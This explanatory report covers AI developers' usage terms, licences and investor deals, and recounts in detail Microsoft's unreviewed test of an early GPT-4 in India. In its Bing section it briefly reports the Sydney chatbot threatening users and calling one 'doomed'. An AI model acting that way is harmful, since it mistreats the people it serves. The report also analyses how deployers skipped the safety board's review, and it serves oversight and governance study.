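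A deployer that disputes a suspension has slow remedies. Under Anthropic's terms, it must first try to settle the dispute informally for 45 days and can then go to arbitration. A start-up with one product could lose most of its customers in that time. The deployer can ask a court for an emergency order to restore access, but it would probably have to show that the belief behind Anthropic's suspension was unreasonable, not just mistaken.

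### Changing the rules

Developers can change their rules while a deployer's product is on the market. Under its terms, Anthropic "may update these Terms at any time", and most changes take effect 30 days after it posts them. OpenAI also gave 30 days' notice this year when it announced new usage policies on 21 October that took effect on 20 November.

Anthropic has loosened and then tightened its rules on high-risk uses. In August 2025, it limited the requirements for human review and disclosure to consumer-facing uses, which exempted dealings between businesses. The current usage policy has no such exemption, and its list of high-risk decisions includes hiring, promotion, pay and even shift scheduling. A firm that sold Claude-based screening software to employers could reasonably have thought itself exempt in 2025. Now, unless the firm switches to another model, the employers need a qualified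 reviewer and must notify applicants.

Customers with signed contracts have had more protection from policy changes. Under the May 2025 agreement, OpenAI's policy changes did not apply to order forms that both sides had already signed, unless the law required the change. A small company that ordered through OpenAI's website did not have this protection. Even for customers with signed order forms, new rules for a new service applied as soon as they used it. Developers now release models every few weeks, so a deployer that wants to keep up may not stay on its old rules for long.

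### Indemnities and caps

An indemnity is a promise to pay another party's losses from specified claims. Anthropic promises to defend a paying customer, and to cover any judgment, if someone claims that Claude's training data or output "violates any third-party intellectual property right". The promise excludes some claims, such as those that arise because the customer altered the output or combined it with other technology.

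In return, the customer must cover claims against Anthropic that relate to the customer's own data or to uses that break the usage policy. If a hacked bank sued Anthropic over the coding assistant, the coding company would have to pay for Anthropic's defence and any damages the court awarded, unless Anthropic's own misconduct or breach caused the claim. Under the harsher May 2025 OpenAI agreement, the customer had to cover any claim related to its own application, even if it had broken no rule.

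OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, give deployers a financial reason to leave safeguards on. An API customer loses its protection against copyright claims over outputs if it or its users "disabled, ignored, or did not use" relevant filters or safety features. The incentive is narrow because OpenAI offers no such protection for other kinds of harm.

Buying a model through a cloud company may not add legal protection. In the May 2026 version of its service terms, AWS promised to defend customers against claims over the output of a list of Amazon's own models and products. The list did not include Claude on Bedrock, so the coding company would have to seek that defense from Anthropic.

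For most other claims, Anthropic's terms limit what either side owes the other to the "Fees paid by Customer for the Services in the previous 12 months", and neither can recover lost profits. For test versions of its products, Anthropic owes at most $1,000 or those fees, whichever is lower.

Suppose the coding company paid Anthropic $200,000 last year. If Anthropic wrongly cuts off its access and the business collapses, the company can recover at most that amount. But the cap does not apply to indemnities, so if the hacked bank wins $5 million from Anthropic, the coding company could owe Anthropic the full $5 million. A company that size may go bankrupt, and its promise to cover Anthropic's losses would then be worth little.

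The cap also limits what Anthropic could win by suing a customer directly for breaking the usage policy. Suspending the customer costs almost nothing and takes effect the same day, so a developer has little reason to go to arbitration over an ordinary breach.

### Licences for open weights

Meta's licence for Llama 4, its open-weight model family of April 2025, contains many of the same clauses. Anyone who uses the models must follow Meta's acceptable use policy, and anyone who passes them on must include a copy of the licence. Companies that had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the models need separate permission, which Meta can refuse. The licence also does not allow companies based in the European Union to use the models, although Europeans may use products that others build with them.

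If a holder breaks the licence, Meta can terminate it, and the holder must then delete the model. But the model keeps working after termination unless the holder deletes it. To enforce the licence, Meta would have to discover the breach without seeing any traffic, and then sue.

Some open licences list no forbidden uses. Alibaba released its Qwen3 models under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that allows use for any purpose. A company that runs Qwen3 on its own servers has therefore made Alibaba no promises about how it will use the model. If the company rents Qwen3 through Amazon's Bedrock service instead, it must follow Amazon's list of forbidden uses, though Alibaba set none.

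A developer that wants to enforce a licence on model weights would prefer to sue for copyright infringement rather than breach of contract. A contract binds only those who accepted it, which may not include someone who got Llama from a file-sharing site, but copyright binds everyone. A copyright suit can also lead to a court order against further copying, whereas damages for breach of contract are hard to prove when the model was free.

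Weights probably do not qualify for copyright. American law protects original expression by a human author. The Supreme Court held in *Feist v. Rural* (1991) that hard work alone earns no protection, and a federal appeals court held in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) that a machine cannot be a work's author. Weights are billions of numbers that no engineer picks, because an automated process adjusts them until the model predicts its training data well.

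Whether copyright covers raw model weights is unsettled, but the case against it looks stronger. Developers can argue that engineers choose the data, the design and the training method, much as a photographer chooses the subject and the light and leaves the camera to record the picture. The comparison has some merit, but a photographer can see roughly what the picture will look like, while an engineer who looked at two sets of weights could not tell which expressed their own choices. Other rights may give developers some protection. European law protects some databases because they were expensive to compile, though it is unclear whether weights count as a database. Trade secret law protects weights that a developer keeps private, but not those it has published.

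Even if copyright protects a model's weights, breaking a use restriction may not infringe that copyright. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), an appeals court allowed a programmer to enforce the conditions of an open-source licence through copyright. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), another appeals court held that players who used bots in an online game broke their contract but did not infringe copyright, because the rule against bots had nothing to do with copying. A ban on writing malware with Llama looks more like the rule against bots. Meta's best argument would be that it had terminated the licence, so every later copy was unauthorised.

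Developers can use a copyright claim to slow the spread of a model even if no court has tested the claim. In March 2023, Meta sent GitHub a copyright notice about a tool for downloading leaked copies of the first Llama model, and GitHub removed the tool. Websites usually act on such notices without waiting for a court to decide whether the copyright exists. However, removal doesn't affect copies that people already have.

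### Private rules, public effects

Usage policies limit what millions of people can do with AI. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, compared the policies of 30 developers and counted 127 distinct restrictions. Developers rarely disclosed how they enforced these restrictions. The policies have changed many times since, so the count is out of date.

Critics regard this as private law without accountability. One company writes the rule, looks for breaches, decides who is guilty and hears the appeal. OpenAI, for instance, invites customers to appeal if they think it has made a mistake, but it reviews those appeals itself. It can also exempt a chosen partner from a rule that binds that partner's competitors.

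A common argument for relying on company policies is that legislation takes too long. OpenAI added rules on code generation on 4 August 2021, six days before it began offering its Codex coding model through its API in a private beta. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, but it did not enter into force until August 2024. A company's policy may be the only rule available against a new kind of misuse for years.

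This is a good reason to let developers write rules quickly, but they can drop rules just as quickly. Anthropic narrowed its high-risk requirements in 2025 and widened them in 2026, and the job applicants affected by those requirements had no say in either change. It would not slow developers down to publish how many deployers they suspend, why they suspend them, and which customers have exemptions.

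## What say do investors and licensees get over release?

A company that invests billions of dollars in a developer can negotiate its own terms, while a small deployer accepts the developer's standard terms or looks for another model. The investor may get a licence to the models, a right to approve some of the developer's corporate decisions, or conditions on when it pays.

Some of the best evidence of what an investor gets for its money comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its largest investor, Microsoft. The case made parts of the companies' contracts and correspondence public. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later left, had tweeted in 2020 that it was "essentially captured by Microsoft". He lost the case in May 2026 (Ruwitch, 2026). GeekWire reviewed more than 200 of the documents and warns that they are a partial record selected to support Musk's claims.

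### Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models

The two companies have rewritten their agreement several times since 2019. The table shows what Microsoft could use at each stage. The rows for 2025 and 2026 are based on the companies' own short summaries of their contracts.

| Agreement | What Microsoft could use | For how long | What would end its rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 ($1 billion) | OpenAI technology short of AGI | No date announced | AGI |
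| September 2020 | GPT-3, under an exclusive licence | No date announced | Presumably AGI |
| January 2023 ($10 billion) | OpenAI technology short of AGI, exclusively | Through 2030, as Microsoft stated in 2025 | AGI |
| October 2025 | Models and products, even after AGI; research methods | Models and products through 2032; research through 2030 at the latest | The end dates; AGI would also end the research rights and the exclusivity |
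| February 2026 | No change | No change | No change |
| April 2026 | Models and products, no longer exclusively | Through 2032 | The end date |

AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can do most work better than people can.

The "exclusive" licence kept out other firms, such as Amazon, but OpenAI could still sell its own models, as Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified, according to Piedmont Exedra's trial report. As far as the published terms show, each partner could put a model in its own products without asking the other, apart from the review that a joint Deployment Safety Board was supposed to carry out from 2021.

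The public has sometimes learned of these deals late. Microsoft agreed in March 2021 to invest up to $2 billion more but did not disclose this until January 2023. Some terms in force today may still be unknown outside the two companies.

Microsoft also wanted to be able to carry on without OpenAI. Nadella testified that the company was "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI" and wanted access to the intellectual property from the partnership, GeekWire reported. Microsoft won the right to place 20 of its employees inside OpenAI, and eventually one for every ten OpenAI employees. In 2023 Nadella told New York magazine that if OpenAI disappeared, "We have all the IP rights and all the capability", a remark that came up again at the trial, according to The American Bazaar. OpenAI can't simply cut off a licensee with those rights, as it could an API customer.

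The October 2025 terms show that the older contract had also limited what OpenAI could release. OpenAI (2025) announced that it was "now able to release open weight models that meet requisite capability criteria". It could also now sell API access to US national security customers on any cloud. Before that, Microsoft apparently had a say over the form in which OpenAI released a model and how it reached some customers. The restriction on open-weight releases can't have been absolute, because OpenAI had published two such models that August. Either Microsoft agreed to those or the contract already allowed them.

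Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft has published the capability criteria for models that OpenAI may give away. The criteria might set a maximum, to keep OpenAI from giving away models good enough to compete with the ones Microsoft sells. They might instead set a minimum, so that OpenAI releases only useful models. A maximum would also have some safety value, even if its purpose was commercial.

In February 2026 OpenAI announced a partnership with Amazon. In a joint statement the same day, Microsoft and OpenAI said that their own terms had not changed. Any "stateless" request to an OpenAI model, meaning one answered without stored memory of earlier requests, would still run on Microsoft's Azure cloud, even if it came through a product built with Amazon.

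This position lasted two months. OpenAI's plan to sell its products through Amazon's cloud triggered a renegotiation, which Nadella and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly handled themselves, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*. Under the amendment that OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April, OpenAI can sell all its products on any cloud.

Microsoft kept one right that affects release dates. OpenAI's products must ship first on Azure, "unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support the necessary capabilities". Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, paraphrases this as "unable or unwilling", but the published wording has "and". If a new OpenAI agent needed a feature that Azure lacks, and Microsoft promised to build it by spring, Foley's reading would let OpenAI launch on Amazon's cloud immediately. On the literal reading,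 OpenAI might have to wait, because Microsoft would not have chosen against supporting the feature. The full contract may settle this. Either way, the clause governs which cloud gets a product first and gives Microsoft no right to stop the release altogether.

### The AGI clause

From 2019, Microsoft's licence covered only technology that OpenAI developed before AGI. OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached AGI, according to an older OpenAI web page quoted in CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft*. That decision would have cut Microsoft off from future models, though Microsoft could presumably have kept running the older ones.

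The AGI clause gave OpenAI an unusual power over its largest deployer. If OpenAI's board had decided in 2024 that a new model was AGI, it could have withheld the model from Microsoft without showing that Microsoft had broken any rule or that the model was dangerous. Microsoft's products would have stayed on the previous version. Fortune (2025) described the clause as a possible way to end or change Microsoft's rights, and reported that Microsoft worried about a premature declaration of AGI.

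The weak point of the 36-page contract from 2019 was its definition of AGI. The contract became a trial exhibit, and *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* quotes the definition as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". Two honest experts could disagree for years about whether a given model meets it.

OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed on a more measurable definition of AGI in 2023. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes reporting by The Information that OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. A profit test is easier to apply but has little to do with safety. An extremely dangerous model that was not very profitable would have stayed within Microsoft's licence,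 and OpenAI's board could not have used the clause to withhold it.

The October 2025 terms added a requirement that an independent panel of experts verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. As announced, the panel could reject a premature declaration but could not make one itself. OpenAI did not say who would choose the panel's members or how long they could take to decide.

The panel's decision mattered less than the board's had, because Microsoft's rights to models and products now continued after AGI. Verification that AGI had been reached would have ended Microsoft's exclusivity, its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods and the sharing of revenue. Microsoft also became free to pursue AGI by itself, which The Decoder reported it had been barred from doing until 2030. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) dates Microsoft's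 rights to AGI to the 2023 deal, but that is probably a mistake, since OpenAI listed them among the changes in 2025.

Willison, Foley and The Decoder all read the April 2026 terms as the end of the AGI clause. Willison's evidence is that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". That phrase covers only the payments, but the rest of the announcement supports the same reading. Microsoft no longer has any exclusivity that a declaration of AGI could end, and its licence to models and products runs through 2032 with no mention of AGI. The one possible exception is Microsoft's research rights. The announcement doesn't mention them, so a declaration of AGI might still end them.

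There is a similar gap over safety. In October 2025 OpenAI wrote that Microsoft's rights included models after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". It did not explain what these were or who would decide whether they were appropriate. The April announcement, which Microsoft published in nearly identical words, contains nothing about guardrails or safety review. The guardrails may still be in the contract, since terms that an amendment does not change normally stay in force, but nothing public confirms this. If the contract no longer distinguishes models before and after AGI, it is also unclear which models the guardrails would apply to.

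Since OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company, has been able to halt a release. If the committee halted a model after Microsoft had received the weights, Microsoft would probably hold it back too, if only to protect its reputation. However, the published terms do not establish that Microsoft would be required to do so.

### Approval rights over OpenAI's structure

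Microsoft's first investment in OpenAI gave it an effective veto over major corporate decisions. According to an internal OpenAI memo from June 2019, "Major Decisions" needed the approval of investors who had contributed a majority of the money. These included changes to the company's structure and any merger or dissolution. Microsoft had contributed 85% of the money.

Dario Amodei, who then led safety work at OpenAI and now runs Anthropic, thought OpenAI's deal with Microsoft betrayed a promise in OpenAI's charter. The charter committed OpenAI to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious rival that came close to building AGI first. In Amodei's account, which The New Yorker published in April 2026 and Tech Brew summarised, preserving this promise was his top demand in the Microsoft negotiations, and Altman agreed to it. As the deal was closing, Amodei found a provision that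 let Microsoft block OpenAI's mergers, and concluded that it undid most of the charter. Amodei says Altman denied the provision existed until Amodei read it aloud. Altman told the magazine that he did not remember this.

Amodei runs OpenAI's main competitor and has a motive to tell the story this way, but the 2019 memo supports his central claim that Microsoft could block a merger. Whether that made the promise meaningless is more debatable. OpenAI could have stopped competing and shared its research with a rival without merging. But to merge with the rival or shut down, it would have needed the consent of Microsoft, an investor that stood to lose a great deal of money.

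The same approval right, which formally covered corporate structure and not model releases, later helped Microsoft renegotiate its licence. In 2025 OpenAI wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a social purpose alongside profit. A large investment led by the Japanese company SoftBank depended on completing the change by the end of the year. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive, testified that the change needed Microsoft's approval. Microsoft gave it, and secured a licence that ran two years longer and no longer stopped at AGI, which helped it keep access to OpenAI's most advanced models. Microsoft also made concessions, including giving up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's new cloud business.

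### Influence without a vote

OpenAI's early investors had no vote on management decisions (Fortune, 2025), and Microsoft had no seat on the board. Wetter described this as "Zero voting rights". ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 suggests that votes gave little control over release anyway. Two OpenAI board members, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, testified that they had no advance notice of the launch and found out from screenshots on social media.

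Microsoft was better informed about the paid version of ChatGPT. In January 2023, Nadella texted Altman to ask when OpenAI would start charging for ChatGPT. Altman hoped to be ready by the end of the month and asked whether Nadella had a preference. "Overall getting this in place sooner is best", Nadella replied. OpenAI launched the paid version on 1 February, after a short delay over legal issues.

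This is weak evidence of control, because Altman already wanted to move fast as demand exceeded OpenAI's computing capacity, and the exchange concerned a subscription rather than a new model. The exchange does show a chief executive consulting an investor about a launch date, though no known contract gave the investor a right to set it. Money had also influenced OpenAI's priorities the year before. Mira Murati, then a senior executive, testified that Altman called a $100 million revenue target important for keeping Microsoft's investment coming.

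In November 2023, OpenAI's board used its strongest formal power and fired Altman. Microsoft learned of this only minutes before Altman did. Within three days, Nadella had publicly offered jobs to Altman and key colleagues, and Microsoft was ready to take the rest of the staff at an estimated cost of $25 billion. Toner testified that the offer "changed the calculus for us", because it made the employees' threat to leave credible. The board relented and Altman returned.

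Nadella and other Microsoft executives then commented on candidates for the new board. Nadella objected to Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. OpenAI appointed neither. Nadella testified that Altman and others at OpenAI had asked for these opinions and that the board could have ignored them. Legally it could have, but by then the old board had little bargaining power left.

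Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella proposed mostly business leaders for OpenAI's new board and told the court, "I didn't think the challenge was safety." The board oversees OpenAI's releases, so Microsoft's preferences may have affected later release decisions without Microsoft having a say in them. Microsoft took a non-voting observer's seat on the new board and gave it up in July 2024, while competition authorities were looking into the partnership.

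### Amazon and Google

Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic give them even less formal power. The table compares these investments with Microsoft's and with Amazon's newer one in OpenAI.

| Investor and developer | Stake | Board and votes | Cloud commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft in OpenAI | About 27% in October 2025 | No board seat | OpenAI agreed to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services |
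| Amazon in OpenAI | $50 billion planned | No governance rights published | OpenAI agreed to use 2 gigawatts of Amazon's chips |
| Amazon in Anthropic | Capped at 12% | No board seat; non-voting shares before the stock market filing | Anthropic trains and sells models on Amazon's cloud |
| Google in Anthropic | 14% in early 2025 | No votes, board seat or observer at that time | Anthropic rents Google's chips and sells models on its cloud |

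Anthropic has arranged its shares so that outside investors can't take over. It filed to list on the stock market in October 2026 with five classes of common stock, only one of them for sale (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Its seven founders would hold 50.1% of the votes on general matters through a single special share, and a separate trust would elect most of the board, according to Popular AI (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. Mowshowitz (2026) adds in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

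Investors' influence comes mainly from the conditions they attach to funding. In *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, Rijo (2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets and that Amazon's funding depends on milestones for computing capacity. The targets are redacted in the filing. If Anthropic were slightly short of a revenue target when its testers found a problem in a model due out the next week, delaying the model could put billions of dollars at risk, even if Google made no demands.

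For now Anthropic could probably afford to lose that money. Mowshowitz estimates that it has $131 billion on hand, most of what it has ever raised. Its computing bills are harder to escape, since most of them presumably come due whether or not it releases its next model on time. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that the filing shows $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure, and Mowshowitz puts the company's total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion.

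Amazon and Google are also Anthropic's largest sources of revenue, according to the investment research firm PitchBook (2026). If Amazon disliked Anthropic's release decisions, it could promote other models more heavily to its cloud customers without breaking any publicly known promise.

So far, though, Anthropic has not just released whatever would earn its investors the most. Its limits on who may use Mythos cost Amazon's and Google's cloud businesses potential sales, and Anthropic required Amazon to accept human review of Fable traffic. An investor with real control over release would probably have refused both.

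### What the competition authorities found

Regulators have seen more of these contracts than the public has. In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission reported on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. They found that the cloud companies had obtained consultation, control and exclusivity rights, which varied by deal. The developers also had to spend much of the invested money on their investors' clouds. The staff's concerns included the cost of switching clouds and the investors' access to sensitive technical information. Their main findings did not include a right to approve or delay a model.

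A consultation right obliges the developer to hear the investor's views before deciding on a release. This is much weaker than a veto, but it matters if the investor also supplies most of the developer's computers. The developer would then find an objection hard to ignore, even if the contract allowed it to.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined how far each investor could steer the developer's policy, which bears more closely on release. British merger law distinguishes "material influence" over a company's policy from control of it. In March 2025 the CMA concluded that Microsoft had gained material influence over OpenAI in 2019 but had not since gained control. In November 2024 it had found that Google did not have even material influence over Anthropic. It never reached a view on Amazon's influence over Anthropic, because Anthropic's British business was too small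 for the deal to qualify for review.

These decisions count against the claim that Microsoft had captured OpenAI, but they are about competition in general. A company can lack control over a developer's overall policy and still hold a licence that lets it ship a particular model. The CMA also made its decision before the 2025 restructuring and the 2026 amendment, both of which changed how much the two companies depend on each other.

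OpenAI now buys computing from Amazon, Google and others as well as Microsoft, so no single supplier can threaten it as Microsoft once could. Microsoft has also come to rely on OpenAI as a customer. Foley reports that OpenAI accounted for 45% of Microsoft's $625 billion backlog of cloud orders, or about $280 billion. Microsoft would put some of those orders at risk if it withheld computing power to force or block a release.

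## What happened when Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India?

In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 on Bing users in India, before OpenAI had released the model. The two companies had set up a Deployment Safety Board to review new models before release, but the board had not reviewed this test. Microsoft first denied that the test had skipped review, then confirmed it. Deployers rarely admit to skipping a review they had agreed on with a developer, so the episode is unusually good evidence of how well such agreements constrain them.

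### How the board was meant to work

In October 2023, before a summit on AI safety in Britain, Microsoft described the DSB to the UK government. It said the companies had established the board's processes in 2021, well before any law required such a review.

Microsoft and OpenAI together defined capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model needs a review before its "first release or downstream deployment". When a model reached a threshold, staff at both firms documented for the board how each firm had identified, measured and reduced the model's risks. The documents included findings from testers who attacked the model and, in some cases, from outside evaluators. The review also covered the model's abilities, because developers often discover some of them only after training.

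After the DSB's review, Microsoft reviewed the finished product without OpenAI. A search engine built on GPT-4 has filters, a system prompt and web access that the bare model lacks, so Microsoft checked whether the safeguards worked in the product. A new OpenAI model therefore had to pass two reviews before it reached Bing users, and OpenAI took part only in the first.

The companies have not published the thresholds, the names of the board's members, how many came from each firm, or any penalty for ignoring the board. It is also unclear from the published description how the board voted, including whether a release would go ahead if OpenAI's members all opposed it and Microsoft's all supported it.

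The more important gap for the India test is that Microsoft did not define "deployment". The people in India were members of the public who did not know they were testing an unreleased model. But a search company constantly tries new features on a small share of its users, and an engineer could honestly think of this as testing before deployment.

### From early access to the Bing launch

OpenAI shared its next-generation model with Microsoft in the summer of 2022, according to Microsoft's search team, which began to explore how to use it in Bing. Microsoft already had a chatbot, code-named Sydney. The company told Semafor that it had been testing a chat feature based on "earlier models" in India since late 2020. The tests had apparently reached Indonesia by November 2022, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft knew the Bing bot was a little weird*.

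On 23 November 2022, a user in India complained on Microsoft's public support forum that Sydney had replied "you are irrelevant and doomed". Fortune (2023) could not confirm that the reply was authentic, but said it resembled replies other people got from Bing three months later. Microsoft confirmed that Sydney was a precursor of the new Bing.

OpenAI's board of directors, which is separate from the DSB, met in December. According to The New Yorker's April 2026 account, Sam Altman assured the directors that a safety panel had approved a range of features in the forthcoming GPT-4. Helen Toner, a director, asked for the paperwork. It turned out that the panel had not approved the two most controversial features, which let users fine-tune the model and use it as a personal assistant.

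Another director, Tasha McCauley, learned of the test only because an employee asked her, as she was leaving the meeting, whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had briefed the directors for hours without mentioning it, though they were responsible for supervising OpenAI.

Microsoft launched the new Bing on 7 February 2023. The Wall Street Journal later reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft about putting such an early model into Bing. According to Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat’s unhinged responses*, OpenAI had raised the risk of "inaccurate or bizarre" answers.

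Bing soon threatened some users and told others about its own consciousness. Because the bot tended to go wrong in long conversations, Microsoft limited them to five turns, as Windows Central reported in *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India*. In its submission to the UK government that October, Microsoft listed limits on conversation length among the steps it had taken to manage Bing's risks. It had also tested the product extensively before launch, including with people who used it normally. Those testers either missed the problem or did not persuade Microsoft to fix it in time.

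OpenAI released GPT-4 under its own name on 14 March. By then, Microsoft had been offering the model to the public for five weeks.

### What Microsoft admitted, and when

The India test became widely known in June 2024, when Roose (2024) wrote in The New York Times about a group of OpenAI insiders who accused the company of recklessness. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had worked on governance at OpenAI until that April. He said that some employees believed the test had used an unreleased version of GPT-4, and had heard that Microsoft did not get the DSB's approval first. The DSB supposedly learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from rolling it out more widely.

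Kokotajlo's evidence was second-hand, and he was a critic of OpenAI. He had been prepared to lose about $1.7 million in OpenAI equity by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, which is a good reason to believe he was sincere. His colleagues could still have passed on a false rumour.

Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, first denied the story, saying that the India tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. The NZ Herald carried a version of the article with this denial. After the article came out, Shaw reversed the denial and said Bing had run "a small flight that mixed in results from an early version of the model" that became GPT-4. (A flight is a trial of a feature on a fraction of live users.) He added that the DSB had not reviewed the tests beforehand but had approved them later.

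Microsoft had admitted the test by July 2024, when the updated Times article with Shaw's second statement was already circulating. Some recent coverage misdates this admission, including a report by Madhyamam, an Indian news outlet, that Microsoft confirmed the test only after The New Yorker's investigation in April 2026. The magazine and the 2026 trial witnesses added detail to what Microsoft had already conceded.

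Madhyamam also reported that OpenAI had advised Microsoft against the India test. If true, this would be much worse, because Microsoft would have ignored a direct objection as well as a procedure. But the same article reported that the test was hidden from OpenAI's leadership at the time, which seems inconsistent unless the advice came from lower down. The outlet may have confused the test with the Bing launch, which OpenAI reportedly did warn about. Microsoft has not confirmed anything that shows it defied an OpenAI decision over India.

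Accounts also differ on which model Microsoft used. The New Yorker called it an early version of ChatGPT, while Microsoft and most other sources call it an early GPT-4. Microsoft is the better source because it ran the test and had no reason to exaggerate. The magazine may have used "ChatGPT" loosely for any OpenAI chatbot. Some accounts name GPT-4 Turbo, but this is almost certainly wrong, because OpenAI was preparing that model for release in 2023. The mistake probably comes from a separate dispute that year, when Altman reportedly told a colleague that GPT-4 Turbo did not need safety approval, citing OpenAI's top lawyer. The lawyer was "confused" about where Altman had got that idea.

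The test came up again in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk's lawyers called Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety employee, who told the jury that Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 through Bing in India before the DSB had evaluated it. Piedmont Exedra reported that all three witnesses that day suggested OpenAI was not properly fulfilling its mission, as one would expect of witnesses for Musk. But Campbell's account of India is more believable because she also made concessions that did not help Musk, including that OpenAI's approach to safety was probably better than that of his own AI company.

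McCauley, who also testified in the case, had voted to fire Altman. Because she heard about the test from an employee, her testimony is good evidence of what OpenAI's directors did not know, but weak evidence of what was running inside Bing. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, so it did not have to decide whom to believe and made no finding about India.

Microsoft's statements about when its safety board began do not obviously agree. In the original denial, Shaw said that "a predecessor to the safety board" had approved the first release of GPT-4 technology in early 2023, but Microsoft told the UK government that it had set up the DSB's processes in 2021. Perhaps the board only changed its name. Or perhaps the process was looser in 2022 than Microsoft later made it sound, in which case the employee who spoke of a "breach" may have been describing a rule that Microsoft's engineers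 did not think applied to them. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, clearly thought it did, and told The New Yorker that the review "just was kind of completely ignored".

### A small test and a bad precedent

Campbell testified that the model itself posed no huge risk, but that OpenAI needed to "set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful", according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*.

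There are good reasons to think that skipping the safety review carried fairly little risk. The test was small, it mixed GPT-4's answers with others, and the DSB later approved it. The harm users reported was rudeness. GPT-4 is also far weaker than the models that developers now restrict to approved partners.

There is little evidence that a proper review would have caught Sydney's behaviour in November and spared Microsoft the embarrassment of February. Sydney had run on older models since 2020, and the flight only mixed in some results from GPT-4, so nobody outside Microsoft can tell which model produced the reply calling the user doomed. More importantly, Microsoft says that the version it launched in early 2023 did pass a review, and that version misbehaved in public. If the DSB approved the February launch, it might well have approved the November test too.

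Microsoft did not follow the procedure in India, but it apparently did for the Bing launch and still released a product that was not ready. A stronger power to block releases would therefore have helped only in India, because a board has to notice a problem before it can use its veto.

Campbell's point about precedent is more convincing. Suppose a product manager at Microsoft in 2023 wanted to try another unreleased model on live users. DSB approval might take weeks. The manager's colleagues had skipped the wait the year before, the board had approved their test afterwards, and there is no public sign that Microsoft or OpenAI disciplined anyone. Running the test and apologising later if necessary would have been the sensible choice for the manager's career.

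There was a case for approving the test after it had started, because the board had to decide whether it could continue, and stopping a harmless test just to make a point would have been petty. But the board could also have reported the lapse to the directors of both companies. At least one OpenAI director heard nothing official about it.

### Why the board could not stop the test

Microsoft did not need the DSB's cooperation to run GPT-4. Lokmat Times, which summarised the Wall Street Journal's report, wrote that only a few teams inside Microsoft had access to the code and weights of OpenAI's models. If that was already so in 2022, the Bing team needed help from those teams, but nothing from OpenAI, to put the model into a search engine.

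OpenAI could have blocked an API customer until the board approved the test, but it had only Microsoft's promise to wait for that approval.

Many review bodies rely on people keeping a promise to wait for their approval. A hospital's ethics committee cannot physically stop a doctor from giving patients an untested drug, but doctors usually wait because the hospital can fire them, the regulator can take away their licence and journals will refuse to publish the results. These penalties work only if someone finds out, which is likely in a hospital full of nurses, pharmacists and written records.

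The DSB apparently had much less to rely on. If Kokotajlo's account is right, it found out about the test because Bing was behaving strangely toward users, so a polite version of GPT-4 might have gone unnoticed for longer. The companies have not disclosed any penalty that the DSB could impose. OpenAI could have complained, but in the winter of 2022 it was weeks away from announcing Microsoft's $10 billion investment. There is no direct evidence that OpenAI kept quiet because of the money, but few chief executives would accuse their largest investor of breaking a safety rule at that moment over a small test in a search engine.

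A technical block would have had drawbacks too. Microsoft needed early access to GPT-4 to build a product around it, and some of the product's flaws show up only when the model is connected to search results. If OpenAI had kept the model on its own servers until the review was over, Microsoft would have had less time to find them. It might have been enough to let Microsoft's engineers use the early model freely but require a second person, from OpenAI, to approve any connection to live users. Microsoft owned the machines, so it could still have bypassed this requirement, but someone would have had to do so deliberately.

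### What governs such a release now

The section on release decisions in Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) does not mention the DSB. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its rules for dangerous capabilities, revised in February 2026, mentions neither the DSB nor OpenAI. The companies may have kept the board going under a contract that nobody outside has seen. But Microsoft used to present the DSB to governments as a central part of its safety process, so these omissions suggest that the board has at least become less important.

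Microsoft now describes a release process of its own. Employees answer a few factual questions about what they want to release, and the answers determine which requirements apply. From July 2025 to June 2026, employees submitted nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features for review.

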